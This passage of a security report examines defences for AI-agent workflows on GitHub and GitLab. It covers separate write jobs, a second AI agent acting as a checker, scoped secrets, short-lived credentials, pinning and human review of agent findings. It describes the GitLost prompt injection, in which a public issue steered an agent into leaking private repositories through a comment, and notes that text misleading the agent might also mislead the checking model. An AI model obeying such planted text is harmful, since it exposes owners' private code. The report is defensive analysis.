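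GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a run in three stages, with the work divided somewhat as in ClusterFuzz. The agent's job has read-only permissions by default. To open a pull request or post a comment, the agent records the request in a file. A second job checks the file, and if it finds no problem, further jobs carry out the requests, each with its own write permission.

Suppose the agent has found a flaw in the image library and is about to propose a patch and comment on an issue. Each action runs in a separate job with its own write permissions, whereas at CodeRabbit one key carried them all. The job that opens the pull request can write to code and pull requests, and the job that comments can write only to issues. If a planted instruction tells the agent to delete a release, there is no job that does this.

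The agent's requests go through two kinds of checks before they reach these jobs. Fixed rules can limit how many pull requests a run may open and remove anything that looks like a token. A second AI agent then looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy breaches, and returns a pass or a fail. It sees the requests, the patch and the original prompt, but has no write permission. Owners can add ordinary scanners to this stage.

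The second agent normally uses the same model as the first, so text that misleads one might mislead the other. The worst the second agent can do is wrongly approve a write, but that write then goes ahead.

Separating the jobs also doesn't limit what the agent reads. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* summarises GitLost, an attack that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. A public issue steered an agent that could read private repositories and post a public comment. Posting comments was part of the job, so the agent could expose private material without write access of its own. The owner could have prevented this by giving the agent's token access to only one repository.

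The standard checks look for leaked secrets and harmful patches, so an accurate report of an unfixed vulnerability would pass them. If the agent can only submit results through a pull request on a public project, it could disclose the vulnerability before the project's users are safe. The owner would have to add a check for unfixed vulnerabilities or send the results somewhere private.

GitHub also keeps the model key away from the agent by routing requests through a separate program. Hostile code in the agent's container can't copy the key, but it can presumably still use the model while the job runs, because GitHub warns against relying on the program to check who is calling. Many coding agents expect full access to the machine and break in an ordinary container, so GitHub offers a looser mode that gives the container access to parts of the host machine. The agent can then read and change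 the host's home folder, where developers often keep credentials. That folder should hold little on a fresh runner, though it might hold a lot if a company runs the job on its own machine.

### How far GitHub's March plans have come

In March 2026, shortly after the second attack on Trivy, GitHub (2026) published plans to make workflows safer. The table compares the plans' targets with what GitHub has since announced.

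| Plan | Target for public preview | Latest announced state |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped secrets | June to September 2026 | Absent from GitHub's progress report in July |
| Outbound firewall | September to December 2026 | Technical preview in July, for logging only |
| Limits on who and what can start a workflow | June to September 2026 | Public preview in June, now generally available |
| Locked versions of the tools a workflow uses | June to September 2026 | Public preview in October |

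GitHub plans to introduce scoped secrets, which would tie a password or key to a particular branch or workflow. At present a secret belongs to a whole repository or organisation, which is why the wfx-loot attacker could steal secrets by adding a workflow. With scoped secrets, a new or altered workflow would receive no secrets. GitHub also intends to stop letting everyone who can change code manage secrets.

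The firewall would control where a runner can send data. It sits outside the runner's virtual machine, so an attacker who becomes root on the runner can't switch it off. The Trivy malware had root access on GitHub's Linux runners. But in July, GitHub described a preview that only records outgoing traffic and left blocking to "future work". Trivy's users could have seen a connection to a misspelled address in these records, but only after the malware had sent out their secrets.

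Even with blocking, a list of domains wouldn't have stopped the malware's second method, which stored the stolen data in a new GitHub repository, because nearly every workflow has to reach GitHub. The plan includes rules on the type of web request, which could let a job download from a site without posting to it. An evaluation needs this control if its agents must fetch tools from GitHub, although a request to read a page can still carry out a small amount of data in the address.

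GitHub has moved faster to restrict `pull_request_target`, the trigger behind the first theft at Aqua. Since June, its standard step for fetching code has blocked outsiders' code by default in workflows started by the triggers that attackers commonly exploit. From December 2, 2026, GitHub plans to block `pull_request_target` itself in public repositories unless the owner's policy allows it. Owners who never open the settings page are affected only by changes to defaults, and InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out that many of these changes alter defaults instead of adding options.

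### Credentials issued for one job

A stored secret stays valid until someone revokes it. Developers take about 40 days on average to revoke an exposed credential by hand, and roughly one in five takes more than 90 days, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026). A credential issued for a single job avoids most of this wait. The usual exchange has four steps.

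1. The job asks the platform that runs it for a signed statement of identity, which names details such as the repository, the branch and the workflow.
2. The job sends the statement to the service it wants to use, for example a cloud account or a package registry.
3. The service checks the signature and compares the details with a trust rule that the owner wrote earlier.
4. If they match, the service issues a credential with the permissions in the rule and a short lifetime, often an hour or less.

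The package registry npm offers trusted publishing, which lets people publish without storing a password for the service. GitHub, which owns npm, calls removing long-lived credentials the most effective step against recent attacks. The password manager 1Password sells a broker that does something similar for GitHub workflows. Help Net Security's *1Password targets standing privileges with new access management capabilities* (2026) reports that the broker checks the identity behind each request, limits the credential to one workflow run and logs the delivery. These are the vendor's claims, and the announcement doesn't give the credential's lifetime.

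GitLab checks two identities. When an agent tries to open something, GitLab requires both the agent and the person who instructed it to have permission. The agent can therefore use only

*G*(agent) ∩ *G*(person),

the permissions that both hold. If the agent can read forty repositories and a new employee can read three of them, the agent can read only those three when it works for that employee. This deals with a confused deputy when the person asking has little access, as in Hardy's case of the compiler. It doesn't help when a maintainer asks the agent to read a stranger's bug report, because the maintainer's permissions then apply to whatever the stranger's text gets the agent to do.

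A hostile program inside the job can use the credential for anything in its scope until the credential expires. While the job runs, the program can usually request another one, since the job's identity is genuine. A one-hour lifetime shortens the period of danger by a factor of 960 (40 × 24) compared with the 40-day average, but an hour is still far longer than the five minutes the agent in Microsoft's case needed.

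If a credential's scope includes creating accounts, keys or trust rules, a program can also use it to set up access that lasts after the credential stops working, as wfx-loot did in its victims' cloud accounts. A job that uploads a fuzzing build doesn't need any of these permissions. A narrow scope helps most after an attack, because the team has few old credentials to find and is less likely to repeat Aqua's mistake of missing one.

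Many services still require a stored secret. Of the secrets GitHub detects, its check on new code stops only about 30% from entering a project's history. A new detector reads the surrounding code to recognise database passwords with no fixed format, the kind that Gitleaks and TruffleHog mostly missed. GitHub expects the detector to more than double the number of secrets it can stop.

### Pinning a tool to an exact commit

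Git names each commit with a number computed from its contents and history. If anyone changes the code, the number changes too. Users who had pinned trivy-action to the number of an earlier, clean commit therefore kept running that commit when the attacker moved the tags.

Pins need regular updates. Suppose each of the company's forty repositories has a workflow with the same five outside tools, making 200 pins. If every tool has a new release each month, someone has to change 200 lines a month, although there are only five new releases to read. A bot can make the changes, but if nobody reads the new code, the bot may move a pin to a malicious commit, as Renovate did at k8gb.

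Pins can also keep security fixes out. When GitHub made its code-fetching step safer in June, it decided to also apply the change to older versions. Workflows that use a tag can receive that protection without any edit, but those with an old pin won't get it until someone updates the pin.

A pin covers only the tool that the workflow names. That tool may call others by tag or download a program when it runs. GitHub acknowledges that pinning is hard to manage at scale and that these indirect dependencies stay hidden. It plans to address this with a list, stored with the workflow, that pins every tool the workflow uses, directly or indirectly, to a specific commit. If the code doesn't match the list, the job won't start. Andrea Griffiths, a developer advocate at GitHub, announced the public preview in her newsletter on October 19. Agentic Workflows already pin their tools automatically.

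Delaying an update gives other people time to find problems in it. Since July, GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. The malicious trivy-action was available for about 12 hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided it. In October, GitHub also announced a firewall for npm packages, which is separate from the outbound firewall. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) reports that it can block new versions before they reach a laptop, a build or a coding agent, and that companies can set their own delay. A delay doesn't protect against malware that stays hidden for longer, and it works only if somebody examines new releases during the wait.

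### A researcher between the finding and the report

A platform can require a person to approve a release before it is published. Since May, npm has offered an optional stage that holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. When this stage is used, a hijacked job can submit a malicious release but can't deliver it to users by itself.

GitHub Security Lab, the company's team for finding flaws in open-source software, applies a similar limit to vulnerability reports. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, the researcher Peter Stöckli explains that AI agents audit the code, but before anything is reported, a researcher confirms that each bug is real and decides whether it is serious enough to report. The team generally leaves out lower-severity findings. Each report includes a demonstration of the problem, and the researchers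 typically send it from their own accounts so the maintainer has a person to ask. They also help write and test the fix.

The agent therefore needs no permission to contact anyone. Approving a finding carelessly is also harder than carelessly clicking a prompt, because the researcher has to test the finding and put their name to it. But this work is slow, and Carlini was left with several hundred unvalidated Linux crashes because agents produced findings faster than people could check them.

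Stöckli says this practice contributes to a fix rate of 95%, but he doesn't give the number of reports behind it. The figure is good evidence that the reports are useful, because it measures how often maintainers act on them, but it doesn't measure how secure the software is. If the team reports 100 flaws and maintainers fix 95, the fix rate is 95% whether the projects had 110 flaws in total or 10,000. Leaving out minor findings and helping with repairs probably also raise the rate, and neither shows how many flaws the agents missed.

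### What each control prevents and costs

The table includes the two GitHub controls that aren't yet fully available, because a team choosing its defences needs to know what they would add.

| Control | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves | Cost in delay or lost function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab's sandbox, default setting | The agent contacts an address that nobody allowed | The flow runs unprotected if the sandbox can't start; the agent misuses an allowed site | Downloads and outside tools fail until someone adds their domains |
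| GitLab's sandbox, required | A flow on the standard image runs without the sandbox | A project with its own image or setup commands may still lack isolation | Jobs stop whenever the sandbox can't start |
| GitHub's separate write jobs | A hijacked agent changes the repository directly | The agent leaks private material through an allowed comment, or a bad patch passes the check | Every write waits for the agent to finish and for the check; the agent can request only listed actions |
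| Scoped secrets (planned) | A new or altered workflow receives a secret | An approved workflow misuses its own secret | Someone has to assign each secret to its workflows |
| Outbound firewall (logging only in July) | Once it can block, malware sends secrets to an unknown address | Data leaves through a site that the job needs | Someone has to learn and maintain the list of addresses |
| Credentials for one job | A thief uses a copied credential weeks later | Anything within the scope before it expires, including new ways in | Every service needs a trust rule, and jobs fail if the rule is wrong |
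| Pinning to a commit | A supplier's moved tag changes the code | Someone accepts a malicious update, or the tool downloads other code | Regular updates to review; late security fixes |
| Delay before updates | A malicious release spreads before anyone notices it | Malware that stays hidden for longer than the delay | Three days for ordinary updates through Dependabot |
| Approval before a release | A hijacked job publishes software by itself | A maintainer approves a malicious version | Releases wait for a person |
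| Researcher's review of each report | False or trivial reports reach maintainers | Flaws that the agent missed or the researcher misjudged | Researchers' time; minor flaws mostly go unreported |
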